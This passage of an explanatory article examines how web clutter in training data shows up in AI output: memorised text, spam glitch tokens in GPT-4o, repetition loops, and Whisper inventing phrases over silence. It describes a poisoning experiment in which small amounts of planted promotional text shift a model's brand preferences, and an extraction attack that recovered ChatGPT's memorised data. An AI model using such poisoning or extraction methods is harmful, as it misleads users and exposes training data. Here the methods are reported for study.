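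Fifty characters is a low threshold, and many matches are stock phrases that anyone might write. But when Aerni and colleagues checked human writing on similar tasks, the typical text contained no match. Human-written film reviews averaged over 7%, largely because some reviewers had plagiarised others. The models also copied nearly twice as much in news stories about events before their training ended as in stories about later events, which suggests memorisation and not just common phrasing.

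The amount of copying depended heavily on the task. Encyclopedia entries averaged more than 27% overlap, while half of the short stories written for prompts from one online forum had none. Long copies were rare. About 2.5% of outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Aerni and colleagues examined the longest match from each of nine models, and six of these contained code. In a tutorial on setting up a web server, Claude 3 Haiku copied 1,024 characters of code. Claude 3 Opus copied 1,170 characters from Wikipedia's coverage of black holes. The models also copied quotations, sometimes crediting them to the wrong person or to nobody.

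Aerni and colleagues do not list advertising or page clutter among the kinds of copied text they describe. They read a selection of the matches and did not classify all of them, so they could have missed an occasional advert. Still, the copied text appears to be mostly what the user wanted, with code in the tutorials and encyclopedia prose in the encyclopedia entries. This is roughly what one would expect if a model copies whatever tends to follow its context, since a cookie notice seldom follows a request for a tutorial.

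### What post-training changes

Chatbots differ from base models partly because of their context. The example answers in post-training do not usually end by asking readers to subscribe to a newsletter, and the chat template marks each new conversation as the same kind of text as those examples. Kwon and Zou found that when the template is present, models often respond to a neutral opening such as "Let's think step by step." with a short question about what the user wants. Without the template, the same models wrote fiction, exam questions, Bible commentary and occasionally a social media footer.

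This suggests that post-training makes some memorised text less likely to appear but does not remove it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) gives stronger evidence. The researchers spent $200 on queries to the version of ChatGPT then in use, including requests to repeat a single word, and recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages. Some were boilerplate found across the web, such as alphabetical lists of countries and the copyright headers on source code. In several cases the model ran two memorised texts together, such as the wording of two software licences.

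Post-training may also weaken what a model has learned from promotional text without memorising it. Graf and colleagues tested this in the brand-preference experiment mentioned earlier. They chose three pairs of rivals (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and for each pair wrote 60 short questions with answers that favour one side. One answer claims that Citroën cars handle rough roads better than Renaults. They mixed 40 of the 60 into ordinary web text, at rates between 0.001% and 0.1% of all tokens, and trained models of five sizes from scratch.

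The researchers tested each model on the 20 held-back questions. For each question, they compared the probability of an answer favouring the promoted brand with the probability of the same answer with the brand names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%, and the models trained on clean text scored between 51% and 57%. The researchers then gave every model instruction tuning, which is further training on example conversations, using data that contained none of the promotional text, and repeated the test.

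The table shows how many percentage points the promotional text added to the score when it made up 0.1% of the tokens.

| Parameters | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, the effect was about the same in models of every size. Afterwards, about 40% of it remained in the smallest model and about 14% in the largest. With only 20 test questions for each pair of brands, differences of two or three points are too small to mean much, so the effect on the two largest models may have been close to zero.

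Very little promotional text was enough to shift the base models' preferences. At a rate of 0.001%, a hundredth of the rate in the table, the largest model's preference still shifted by 11.2 points and the smallest model's by 3.0. The gap may have less to do with model size than with how often the same text was repeated in training. Graf and colleagues trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on some 52 billion tokens, of which about 520,000 were promotional at this rate. If each of the 40 questions and answers took up around 50 tokens, each one appeared about 260 times in the largest model's training data and only about 13 times in the smallest model's.

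The layout of the promotional text also made a difference. The figures in the table come from text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which few web adverts resemble. Graf and colleagues also tested a version without any labels, closer to an ordinary comment or sponsored paragraph. It shifted the largest base model by 18.2 points, almost as much as the conversational version. After instruction tuning, the shift was −0.3 points, which is no measurable effect.

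The experiment measures which of two brands a model favours, not whether it prints adverts. A model could favour Citroën without reproducing any sentence from the training text, or it could recite a Citroën advert when given the opening words but otherwise show no preference for the brand. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, and their instruction tuning was briefer than what companies do. A model that scores low after tuning may still retain the promotional text, since the ChatGPT queries recovered memorised passages that were not evident from its normal answers.

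## Does noisy text cause gibberish and endless repetition?

Language models sometimes produce degenerate output that nobody would write on purpose, such as a lottery slogan in the middle of a computer command, or one sentence repeated until the software cuts it off. The slogans come from web spam, but models seem to mishandle them because they trained on too little of that spam. Endless repetition occurs even in models trained on clean text, so noisy text can't be its only cause.

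### How a spam phrase becomes a token

Developers fix a model's list of tokens, its vocabulary, before training starts. Most build it with byte-pair encoding, mentioned earlier. This method starts with very small units (bytes in practice, but characters will do for an example) and repeatedly joins frequent pairs until the vocabulary reaches the planned size.

The Chinese slogan 天天中彩票, roughly "win the lottery every day", consists of 天天 ("every day"), 中 ("win") and 彩票 ("lottery"). Suppose a small sample contains the slogan six times, "lottery" another four times and "every day" another three times, and no other pair occurs more than five times.

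| Merge | Pair joined | Count | The slogan afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 彩 + 票 | 10 | 天 / 天 / 中 / 彩票 |
| 2 | 天 + 天 | 9 | 天天 / 中 / 彩票 |
| 3 | 中 + 彩票 | 6 | 天天 / 中彩票 |
| 4 | 天天 + 中彩票 | 6 | 天天中彩票 |

After four merges the whole slogan is one token, whichever way the tie at the third merge is broken. Ordinary sentences rarely become single tokens, because people word the same thought in different ways and no single wording is frequent enough. Spam sites print identical wording thousands of times. Chinese slogans are also easier to merge into one token, since the software usually splits text at spaces before merging, and Chinese has no spaces between words. An English slogan of several words would normally stay split into several tokens however often it occurred.

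### Spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

OpenAI introduced a new vocabulary with GPT-4o in May 2024. In *Problematic Tokens*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) put its size at 199,997 tokens, about twice the size of GPT-4's. Text split into longer tokens takes less computation to process, and one Chinese passage that took 12 tokens in GPT-4 took only 2 in GPT-4o.

Within days, people examining the new list found that more than 90 of its 100 longest Chinese tokens came from spam sites, according to an MIT Technology Review article quoted in Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* (2024). The blog post then claimed that such phrases make up 90% of the model's training language, but a commenter pointed out that this does not follow. The longest tokens are a tiny and unusual part of a vocabulary, and the vocabulary may be built from different text than the model is trained on.

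Zhang and colleagues, whose estimate for the mC4 corpus was cited earlier, had experts and students label GPT-4o's Chinese tokens by hand. They found 773 polluted tokens among those with three or more characters. Of these, 459 concerned gambling and 219 pornography. The rest came from unofficial game servers and video sites or were out of place.

A table in the paper puts the 773 at 46.6% of all Chinese tokens with more than two characters, but the abstract says "more than 23%" for what it describes as the same group. The lower figure probably includes two-character tokens, since an appendix lists 912 polluted tokens among 3,920 with two or more characters, which is 23.3%. For long tokens, 46.6% is the better figure, but it is also uncertain because it implies a total of about 1,660 long tokens, while a picture of the labelling tool shows only 923.

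Zhang and colleagues found no polluted tokens in the vocabularies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 48 in that of the Qwen models and 17 in that of DeepSeek-V3. The program that labelled the tokens seems to have flagged too many, including, across the vocabularies, "sexual disease", the game League of Legends and an instruction to heat vegetable oil in a pan. The real gap between GPT-4o and the other models may therefore be even larger.

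The researchers then asked the models either to explain a token or to repeat it exactly. DeepSeek-V3 judged the explanations, and the repetitions had to match the token character for character.

| Model | Explained: normal tokens | Explained: polluted tokens | Repeated: normal tokens | Repeated: polluted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.1% | 72.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 43.7% | 96.0% | 54.2% |
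| GPT-4.5 | 81.8% | 47.9% | 97.1% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 46.2% | 96.7% | 51.7% |

GPT-4-turbo still had the older, clean vocabulary, so it received each of the same phrases as several short tokens. It repeated all of them, so the phrases themselves are probably not hard to copy. But it did 13.9 points worse at explaining the polluted phrases than normal ones, so obscure slang may account for part of GPT-4o's 44.3-point drop.

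### Common in one text and rare in the next

When a model fails to repeat one of its own tokens, the usual explanation is that the token is under-trained. A model stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. The vectors start out random, and each becomes useful mainly through training on text that contains its token.

Suppose a developer builds the vocabulary from raw web text but trains the model on text with the spam filtered out. The lottery slogan has its own token but hardly ever occurs in training, so its vector stays close to its starting value. When a user types the slogan, the software converts it into that one token, whose vector gives the model almost no information. Having learned the word for "lottery" doesn't help the model, because it never receives that word separately.

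The first reports of these "glitch tokens" concerned English. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) described tokens that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave very strangely. SolidGoldMagikarp is a Reddit user name. The developer Simon Willison describes another token, " davidjl", which GPT-4 wrote as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL" when asked to repeat it. It may refer to a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum devoted to counting. A name with that many posts would be common in a sample of Reddit pages and rare almost everywhere else.

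*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) introduced a way to find under-trained tokens automatically and estimated that they typically make up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary. Its comparison of models fits the explanation well. GPT-J and Phi-2, which reuse a vocabulary built for another model, have more of these tokens than GPT-NeoX, which has few and whose vocabulary and training text came from the same data. In StarCoder2, a model for programming code, a single document was enough to create an under-trained token.

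The most telling test for GPT-4o changed the tokens but kept the characters the same. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write a sentence with each of 166 Chinese tokens of various lengths. GPT-4o used the requested token in 45.2% of its sentences, compared with 80.7% for GPT-4. When the researchers split each token into shorter words and asked again, GPT-4o's rate rose to 83.7% and GPT-4's to 91.0%. The split version was probably easier, since both models improved, but GPT-4o gained almost four times as many percentage points.

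In one of their examples, web spam led to a hallucination. They asked GPT-4o about a phrase meaning "WeChat official account: win the lottery every day", and it confidently explained a different phrase, a slang term for faking transactions on WeChat. However, a user has to type one of these odd phrases to trigger such an error, so this cannot explain why models invent birthdays.

OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but its open model gpt-oss has the same vocabulary. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) scored every token in the 120-billion-parameter version from the weights alone. The average score appears to be about 10. Reserved tokens that stand for no text scored lowest, at about 0.63, and a dense cluster of Chinese gambling and lottery phrases scored about 0.87. By this measure, the model had learned barely more about those phrases than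 about tokens that never occur.

Zhang and colleagues instead assume that the spam was plentiful in pretraining and missing only from later training, because GPT models tend to answer one spam phrase with others, which random token vectors would not explain. Spam phrases cluster together on web pages, as on the Chinese news page described earlier, so a model could learn to associate them without learning what any of them means. It is hard to tell which explanation is right without OpenAI's training data. In both, the phrase was common in the text used to build the vocabulary and rare at some later stage, so a developer who cleans the later text but keeps the old vocabulary can cause the fault or make it worse.

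For the same reason, a vocabulary is an unreliable guide to what a model trained on. Zhang and colleagues estimated that pages related to a Japanese pornographic actress made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training text, based on the position of her name, a single token, in the model's vocabulary. They checked this by mixing such pages into the Pile at that rate and building a new vocabulary. Her name was at position 181,497, close to its position of 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary. But the position reflects only the text used to build the vocabulary. If OpenAI filtered the training text more strictly, the model may have trained on far fewer of those pages.

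### Lottery slogans that nobody asked for

In all these tests, a person supplied the odd phrase. In early 2026, developers began to report that OpenAI's models were writing such phrases unprompted. In *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, Ryan_Rosztoczy1 described gambling phrases in the messages and code of Codex, the company's coding agent. Another developer in the thread posted a log from 20 February. GPT-5.3-Codex had written a sensible test plan in Japanese, but then, instead of calling a tool to run a command, it wrote the call out as text with 天天中彩票 in the middle. OpenAI's support account replied that it could see the characters.

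In *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, a developer reported that GPT-5.2 wrote a string of lottery brands in place of a tool call, with no web search and no Chinese text in the system's instructions. *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls* reports the same fault in a later model. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reports in *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026) that the problem has since reached ordinary users. OpenAI's support staff acknowledged the problem on 25 July and expected future models to fix it, but since August, ChatGPT has sometimes added fragments of gambling and pornographic adverts to conversation titles.

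Users' logs, which make up most of the evidence, and OpenAI's replies leave little doubt that this happens, though no one has published how often. The phrases match tokens that have been in the vocabulary since 2024, so inherited advertising is a much simpler explanation than the secret advertising deal some users suspected.

But the vocabulary cannot be the whole cause. GPT-4o had these tokens for well over a year before the reports began. The developer who posted the February log saw the fault only in long sessions, and not when the earlier Codex 5.2 did the same task. The GPT-5.2 user could no longer reproduce it after removing two settings, one of which capped tool calls at zero. Under-training alone would also suggest that these tokens rarely appear in output, because training lowers the probability of a token that is almost never the right answer.

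The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) offers a possible explanation, based on another developer's reasoning model. Short bursts of random tokens sometimes interrupted the model's written reasoning before it recovered. The most likely next token at those points was still sensible, often just "the", and the top three typically had about 70% of the probability between them. Much of the rest was spread thinly over many unlikely tokens, and random sampling sometimes picked one. The report argues that training by reward can then make these bursts more common, because it reinforces whatever the model wrote on the way to a correct answer, including any gibberish. It is a guess that something similar happened at OpenAI, but it would explain why a vocabulary from 2024 began to cause this trouble only in 2026.

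### Repetition loops and the choice of the next token

In the GPT-5.2 failure, after the lottery brands, the model also kept repeating the name of the function it was supposed to call until the user restarted the server.

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues attribute repetitive loops to the way software chooses each token from the model's probabilities. For each method of choosing tokens, they had GPT-2 Large write 5,000 continuations of web document openings, each up to 200 tokens long. They counted how many ended with a phrase repeated at least three times.

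| How the software chooses tokens | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|
| Always the most likely token | 73.66% |
| Beam search with 16 candidates | 28.94% |
| Sampling from the top 40 tokens at temperature 0.7 | 8.86% |
| Top-p sampling at 95% | 0.36% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 0.22% |
| Human text, for comparison | 0.28% |

Beam search keeps several candidate continuations and chooses the one with the highest overall probability. The model and its training text are the same in every row except the last, so the differences among those rows come entirely from how the tokens were chosen.

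Loops form because each repetition of a phrase raises the probability that the model will repeat it again. Holtzman and colleagues found this effect for most phrases they tried, even randomly chosen ones. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports that one earlier copy of a sentence raises the probability of another in more than 90% of cases. If, after a few copies, the model gives each further copy a 90% chance, random sampling produces nine more on average before the text leaves the loop. Software that always chooses the most likely continuation would repeat the sentence indefinitely.

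Human writing is also less predictable than text made of a model's most likely tokens. Holtzman and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is the exponential of the average penalty per token in the training loss. It can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. Human text scored 12.38, while the most likely text scored 1.50. They conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so text made only of the most predictable words would not resemble human writing.

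Sampling from all tokens avoids loops but produces gibberish. In one example, the scientists' herd of unicorns turned into "Bolivian Cavalleros" that speak a "paradisiacal Bolivian linguistic thing". Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, each with a tiny probability, whose combined probability is too high. If unsuitable tokens have a combined chance of 2% at each step, a 200-token passage will contain about four of them on average, and only 1.8% of such passages will contain none. Each bad token also becomes part of the context for the tokens that follow. Top-p sampling works better because it excludes most of these unlikely tokens.

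### Repetition in the training text

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, argue that the deeper cause is repetition in the training text. Their main measure, rep-2, is the share of word pairs that are repeats:

rep-2 = 1 − (number of different word pairs) / (number of word pairs)

"The cat sat and the cat slept" has six pairs of neighbouring words, five of them distinct, so its rep-2 is 1/6, or about 17%.

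The researchers took five datasets, including Wikipedia articles, court opinions and web pages, and sorted the texts in each by rep-2. They split each dataset into six parts with equal numbers of words and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. The models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, amplifying the repetition more than tenfold. This is only a correlation, since repetitive documents may differ from others in many ways.

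So the researchers ran a more direct test. They trained models on whole datasets but randomly hid repeated phrases 60% of the time, so that the models could not rely on them to predict the next word. For comparison, they hid the same number of randomly chosen words. To generate text, they always chose the most likely token. On the Wikipedia articles, rep-2 was 47.1% after ordinary training, 38.3% with random words hidden and 9.8% with repeated phrases hidden. Human text scored 3.6%. Results on court opinions and web pages followed the same pattern.

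This is good evidence that choosing the most likely token doesn't have to produce severe repetition. Neither does the standard training objective, since the improved models were trained on it too. However, perplexity on real text rose from 22.0 to 28.3, so the model became worse at predicting what people write. Repetition in ordinary text is often informative. In a sample of 300 cases from the Wikipedia articles, almost half of the repetitions served a grammatical purpose and about a quarter concerned the topic, as when an article about generals keeps mentioning generals. A model that learns to copy topic words from earlier in a text predicts the text better, but can then copy too much when it writes.

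Li and colleagues also argue that rival remedies work because they discourage repetition. One earlier method, which penalises the model during training for predicting words that have already appeared, reduced rep-2 from 47.1% to 12.5%. Penalising only repeated words reduced it to 17.5%, and penalising an equally large random selection of earlier words reduced it to 23.0%. They treat the last result as a failure, but it is less than half the original figure, so the repeated words cannot account for the whole benefit.

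The two explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Holtzman and colleagues changed how the software chose tokens without changing the model, while Li and colleagues changed the training and kept the same method of choosing tokens. A model learns from ordinary text to copy from its context, and always choosing the most likely token turns that copying into a loop. Changing either the training or the way tokens are chosen removes most of the problem.

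Both explanations could hold without noisy text. The Wikipedia articles contain no menus, adverts or spam, but the model trained on them still repeated itself heavily. The model trained on web pages repeated itself more, at 74.0%, but it also predicted its text much less well, so clutter may not be the reason. The Chinese news page, with its many copies of one gambling phrase, is an extreme case of the repetition that Li and colleagues describe. Pages like it could plausibly make loops more common, but the researchers did not test that separately. Deduplication might not help, because it mostly removes copies shared between documents, whereas rep-2 measures repetition within one document.

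Larger models repeat themselves less, but increasing size is an inefficient way to reduce repetition. In the OPT family, repetition fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot. Further training can help more. Training the base Llama 2 model on Alpaca, a set of example instructions and answers with little repetition, lowered its rep-2 from 47.8% to 15.1%. Training it instead on examples made from Wikipedia text, which were more repetitive, raised its rep-2 to 54.1%. Alpaca's answers also tend to be short, which may have taught the model to stop before it began repeating itself.

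Recent work has not settled on a single cause of loops. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on small models that read scanned documents, attributes them to token choice, repetitive data and the internal workings of the model together. Loops still occur with sampling, as they did in Kwon and Zou's test. Many developers add a penalty on tokens or phrases that have already appeared. One such method, DRY, was designed to stop word-for-word loops, but *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) identifies a blind spot in it.

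## Why do speech models write "thanks for watching" over silence?

Speech recognition, which turns recorded speech into text, offers the clearest cases in which a web artefact is also a hallucination. A transcript is a record of what someone said, so if a program adds "Thanks for watching" to the transcript of an empty room, the words come from the web and the transcript is false, because nobody said them. A newsletter line in a recipe is clutter but not a falsehood, because it makes no claim.

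Most of the evidence is about Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in September 2022. Anyone can download it, and many companies still use it. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports about 4.6 million monthly downloads of one version, large-v3.

### How Whisper turns sound into text

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of internet audio and the transcripts that came with it. An encoder converts up to 30 seconds of sound into lists of numbers, and a decoder then writes the transcript one token at a time. The decoder is a language model, but it predicts each token from the sound as well as from the preceding text.

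Bayes' rule shows what should happen when the sound contains no speech:

P(text | sound) ∝ P(sound | text) × P(text)

The first factor on the right is high if the text would account well for the sound, and the second is high if the text is common in transcripts. Very few texts fit clear speech, so the first factor determines the output. If the recording contains only the hum of a fridge, no text fits much better than any other, so the output is the most common text. Whisper does not calculate the two factors separately, but Zolkepli explains its failures in the same way, saying that the decoder defaults to text it assigns a high probability when the sound provides little evidence.

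The model should produce a blank transcript for silence. Radford and colleagues included some segments without speech in the training data and trained the model to predict a special "no speech" token for them. But the probability of this token was too unreliable to use alone, so they also tested whether the average log-probability of the transcript's tokens was above −1 (equivalent to a probability of about 0.37 per token). A stock phrase could easily pass this second test, because the decoder assigns a high probability to its wording.

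Whisper may also have learned from its training data to write certain phrases over silence. "Subtitles by the Amara.org community" is a credit from a website where volunteers subtitle videos. The credit appears on screen, often over closing music, and nobody reads it aloud, so the training data would pair it with the music. A model that writes the credit over music would then be fitting its data correctly, as a text model does when it predicts a newsletter line.

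To clean their data, Radford and colleagues removed transcripts that other software seemed to have written. They also inspected large sources with high error rates and found many incomplete or badly aligned transcripts. But OpenAI has not published the data, so outsiders cannot count the silent passages whose transcripts contained a credit or a farewell.

The researchers did trace one hallucination to a web artefact. Early Whisper models tended to add the speaker's name to a transcript, and the names were plausible but almost always wrong. Many of the web transcripts used in training name each speaker, although a listener can rarely work out a name from 30 seconds of audio. The researchers briefly trained the models further on transcripts without speaker names, and the invented names disappeared.

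### What Whisper writes when nobody speaks

*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test. It used 301,317 clips without speech, mostly everyday sounds such as animals and machines, with some artificial noise and silence. It excluded music and anything that might contain a human voice. Whisper large-v3 wrote words or numbers for 121,378 clips (40.3%).

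| What Whisper wrote | Share of the hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Thank you | 24.76% |
| Thanks for watching | 10.32% |
| So | 3.80% |
| Thank you for watching | 2.58% |
| The | 2.50% |
| Meow | 0.48% |
| Subtitles by the Amara.org community | 0.46% |
| Hello everyone, welcome to my channel | 0.02% |

The two versions of "thanks for watching" and the Amara credit make up 13.4% of the hallucinations, or about 16,000 clips. These phrases plainly come from online video. "So" and "the" are common in any kind of speech, and "thank you" could come from a video's farewell or from ordinary conversation. So web artefacts account for a substantial part of what Whisper invents, but perhaps not for most of it. ("Meow" may even be a fair attempt at transcribing a cat.)

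The phrase depends little on the particular sound. Barański and colleagues cut or extended each of 200 audio files to several lengths. Whisper wrote text for 52.1% of them at one second, 11.6% at ten seconds and 62.3% at thirty. The same file often produced different text at different lengths. At one second and at thirty, the 30 most common phrases made up about 84% of the hallucinations. We would expect this if the decoder mostly defaults to familiar text rather than misrecognizing the sound.

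The stock phrases also differ by language. Zolkepli merged four public lists of Whisper's hallucinations. The merged list covers 100 languages and includes the Russian for "to be continued" and the Malay for "thank you for watching".

### Invented passages in real conversations

Most people use Whisper on recordings of speech, where it invents text less often. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested 13,140 short segments of recorded interviews with people who had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. The researchers ran every segment through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May, looked for extra text that differed between the two runs, and checked it by hand.

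They found invented passages in 312 transcripts, roughly 1%, which came from 187 segments. They judged 38% of these passages harmful. Some described violence, and others invented names, relationships or illnesses. A third group, 8% of all invented passages, gave the text a false source or authority, for instance by thanking viewers or directing readers to a website. After a speaker said "Cinderella danced with the prince and...", Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" Another transcript included an invitation to visit SnowBibbleDog.com. The invitation uses standard wording, but the address looks invented, like the social media accounts that Kwon and Zou found in the output of text models.

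Eight per cent of 312 is only about 25 transcripts, or one in a thousand of all those the researchers produced. The true number is probably higher. Koenecke and colleagues point out that their method misses any invented text that was identical in both runs, and a stock phrase seems more likely than most text to appear in both.

Pauses seem to contribute to inventions. Segments from speakers with aphasia contained more time without speech (41% against 15%) and had inventions more often (1.7% against 1.2%). A larger share of time without speech also predicted inventions after the researchers controlled for aphasia, age and other characteristics. But the difference was small, as segments with inventions were 29% non-vocal on average, compared with 26% for those without.

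To explain the video phrases, Koenecke and colleagues cite a press report that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos as training text for GPT-4. Those transcripts were Whisper's output, so the report doesn't show that Whisper itself learned from YouTube. The phrases are better evidence of that. If the report is correct, though, text models could also pick up artefacts from transcripts, since any sign-offs Whisper invented could have ended up in GPT-4's training data.

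Even if only 1% of segments contain invented text, nearly every long recording can be affected. The segments averaged about ten seconds, so an hour of speech contains around 360 of them. If each had an independent 1% chance of containing invented text, 97% of one-hour transcripts would have at least one such segment. This may be why some developers report much worse results. *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) describes one developer who found invented text in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. It also describes a medical tool based on Whisper, used by more than 30,000 clinicians, that deletes the original audio, so nobody can check the transcript against it.

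When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 segments in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. They attribute the improvement to an update by OpenAI.

### Why the measured rates differ

Zolkepli tested the same large-v3 model as Barański and colleagues but got much higher rates. The model wrote words for 61.9% of clips of room tone (the faint background noise of an empty room), 89.9% of clips of other non-speech sounds and 97.0% of music clips. The room tone figure represents 26 of only 42 clips, and the music clips may contain some singing.

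Reported rates may differ because some researchers count any output, even a lone full stop, while others count only words. When any output counts, large-v3 failed on every one of Zolkepli's clips. The gap between Zolkepli's figures above and the 40.3% from Barański and colleagues must have another cause, since both exclude bare punctuation.

The settings are a more likely reason. Barański and colleagues kept the default settings of OpenAI's software, which include the no-speech check. Zolkepli's clips all produced some output, so the check cannot have been blanking those transcripts. Zolkepli notes that companies often run Whisper on other software that lacks the check, so the higher rates are realistic for them. Barański and colleagues also set the language to English, whereas Zolkepli had Whisper detect it, and the two studies used different clips.

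Two other studies that used the same clips support this explanation. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, ran large-v3 on 8,732 short recordings of city sounds, and it produced some output for 99.97% of them. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, applied the no-speech check to the same collection and found a rate of 76.08%. With the check on, they found rates of 44.25% for a collection of environmental sounds and 21.35% for a third collection, which was also the source of Zolkepli's non-speech clips. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, report 86.88% on their own test set. Whisper's hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which clips and settings were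 used.

### Is the training text or the decoder to blame?

The web transcripts can explain why Whisper writes "thanks for watching" rather than some other phrase, but they do not fully explain why it writes anything. Wang and colleagues also tested Conformer-CTC, a model that labels short slices of sound and has no text-writing decoder like Whisper's. It produced output for only 13.52% of the city recordings, far fewer than Whisper did. The two models learned from different data, so the comparison does not isolate the decoder's effect.

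Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments through speech services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and found no comparable invented text. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. The comparison was unfair to Whisper, because they had chosen the segments on which Whisper failed. Newer models from other companies also write text over noise. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested four of them, and they wrote text for 25.2% to 35.5% of the files, compared with 4.5% for the paper's own model.

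### How filtering can remove the evidence a model needs

Developers often have Whisper, the "teacher", transcribe a large amount of audio, then train another speech model, the "student", on the transcripts. They usually filter out transcripts that look wrong first. NVIDIA's Granary, a large speech corpus, has a filtering step specifically for hallucinations.

Zolkepli argues that this step hides the problem without fixing it. If Whisper writes "thank you for watching" over a clip of music, the filter deletes the clip and its transcript. This removes a bad example, but it also means the student never trains on music paired with a blank transcript. Most speech datasets already contain little silence, because their makers cut recordings to the parts where someone speaks. The student therefore has almost no examples of when to write nothing, and Zolkepli expects it to fail as its teacher does.

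Cutting recordings down to speech largely hides the failure. Zolkepli searched two collections for clips that made Whisper large-v3 repeat itself in a loop or write words where a separate speech detector found no speech. This happened in 54.70% of clips from AudioSet, which consists of uncut YouTube sound, but in 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, which consists of podcasts and YouTube videos cut to speech.

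The argument about students is less well supported. Zolkepli did not test any of the student models on silence. Wang and colleagues mention that Distil-Whisper's developers found this student less prone to hallucination than Whisper on long recordings. So a student may hallucinate less than its teacher even if it lacks the right examples.

Removing bad examples also worked for the invented speaker names. The difference seems to lie in the examples that remained. Transcripts without speaker labels still show the correct output, which is the spoken words with no name. Speech data without silent clips has no examples of the right response to silence. It would be better to keep the silent clips and replace their false transcripts with blank ones.

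Some developers already train on non-speech audio with blank transcripts, but too much of it can make a model miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose developers had added such audio. The model wrote words for only 16.7% of the room-tone clips and 9.3% of the other non-speech clips. But when synthetic voices spoke phrases from the hallucination lists, it recovered only 41.1% of them, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Zolkepli concludes that the model had learned to write less in general rather than to recognise silence. The model's focus on Malay probably explains part of the gap, since the phrases were in 83 languages.

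Wang and colleagues trained a model using only noise with blank transcripts. When they trained the whole decoder this way, it wrote text for 0.01% of the city recordings, but it got every word wrong in a standard test of English audiobooks. They then trained only three of the decoder's 20 attention heads, the components that draw on earlier parts of the text. The model still wrote text for 15.51% of the recordings, but its word error rate on the easier audiobook test rose only from 2.12% to 2.19%. The damage is therefore avoidable, at least on English audiobooks. Such a test can miss failures in other languages, though. Another Malay model in Zolkepli's study matched large-v3 on it but failed in most other languages.

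Zolkepli's remedy is to train the model on non-speech audio with blank transcripts and on recordings in which a synthetic voice actually says "thank you for watching" and similar phrases. Zolkepli trained large-v3 under 33 combinations of settings, each with and without 22,845 of these spoken phrases. Adding them reduced invented words on real recordings without voices in 31 of the 33 pairs and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32.

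The model that Zolkepli considers best wrote words for one room-tone clip (2.4%), down from 26 (61.9%). The table compares this model with the original and with one that had the same settings but no spoken phrases.

| Measure | Original large-v3 | Blank examples, no spoken phrases | Blank examples and spoken phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words written over real audio without voices | 99.9% | 15.0% | 47.8% |
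| Spoken phrases recovered | 69.8% | 51.1% | 82.7% |
| Word error rate, English audiobooks | 3.5% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Character error rate, 58 languages | 30.5% | 68.0% | 39.8% |

The best model is much better than the original at telling the two cases apart, but it still writes words for almost half of the real recordings without voices. At these settings, adding the spoken phrases made the model stay silent less often, which happened in only one other pair. The original model's 99.9% is also inflated, because Zolkepli collected many of the recordings by looking for ones on which large-v3 failed.

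The experiment leaves open why the spoken phrases help. Adding them lowered the share of blank examples from 77% to 47%, so other recordings of speech might have helped too. The test phrases also came from the same speech synthesis process as the training phrases, which probably made them easier to recognise. Even so, the results support the basic point that a model needs to see when a phrase is right as well as when it is wrong. (Training that rewards guessing poses a related problem for text models, which a later section covers.)

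### Adverts in ChatGPT's voice

Models that produce speech may have a similar problem. In 2025, The Decoder's *ChatGPT's voice is now more natural and can consistently translate conversations* mentioned a user who said ChatGPT had suddenly played an advert during a spoken conversation. OpenAI did not run adverts in ChatGPT until February 2026, so a paid placement is unlikely.

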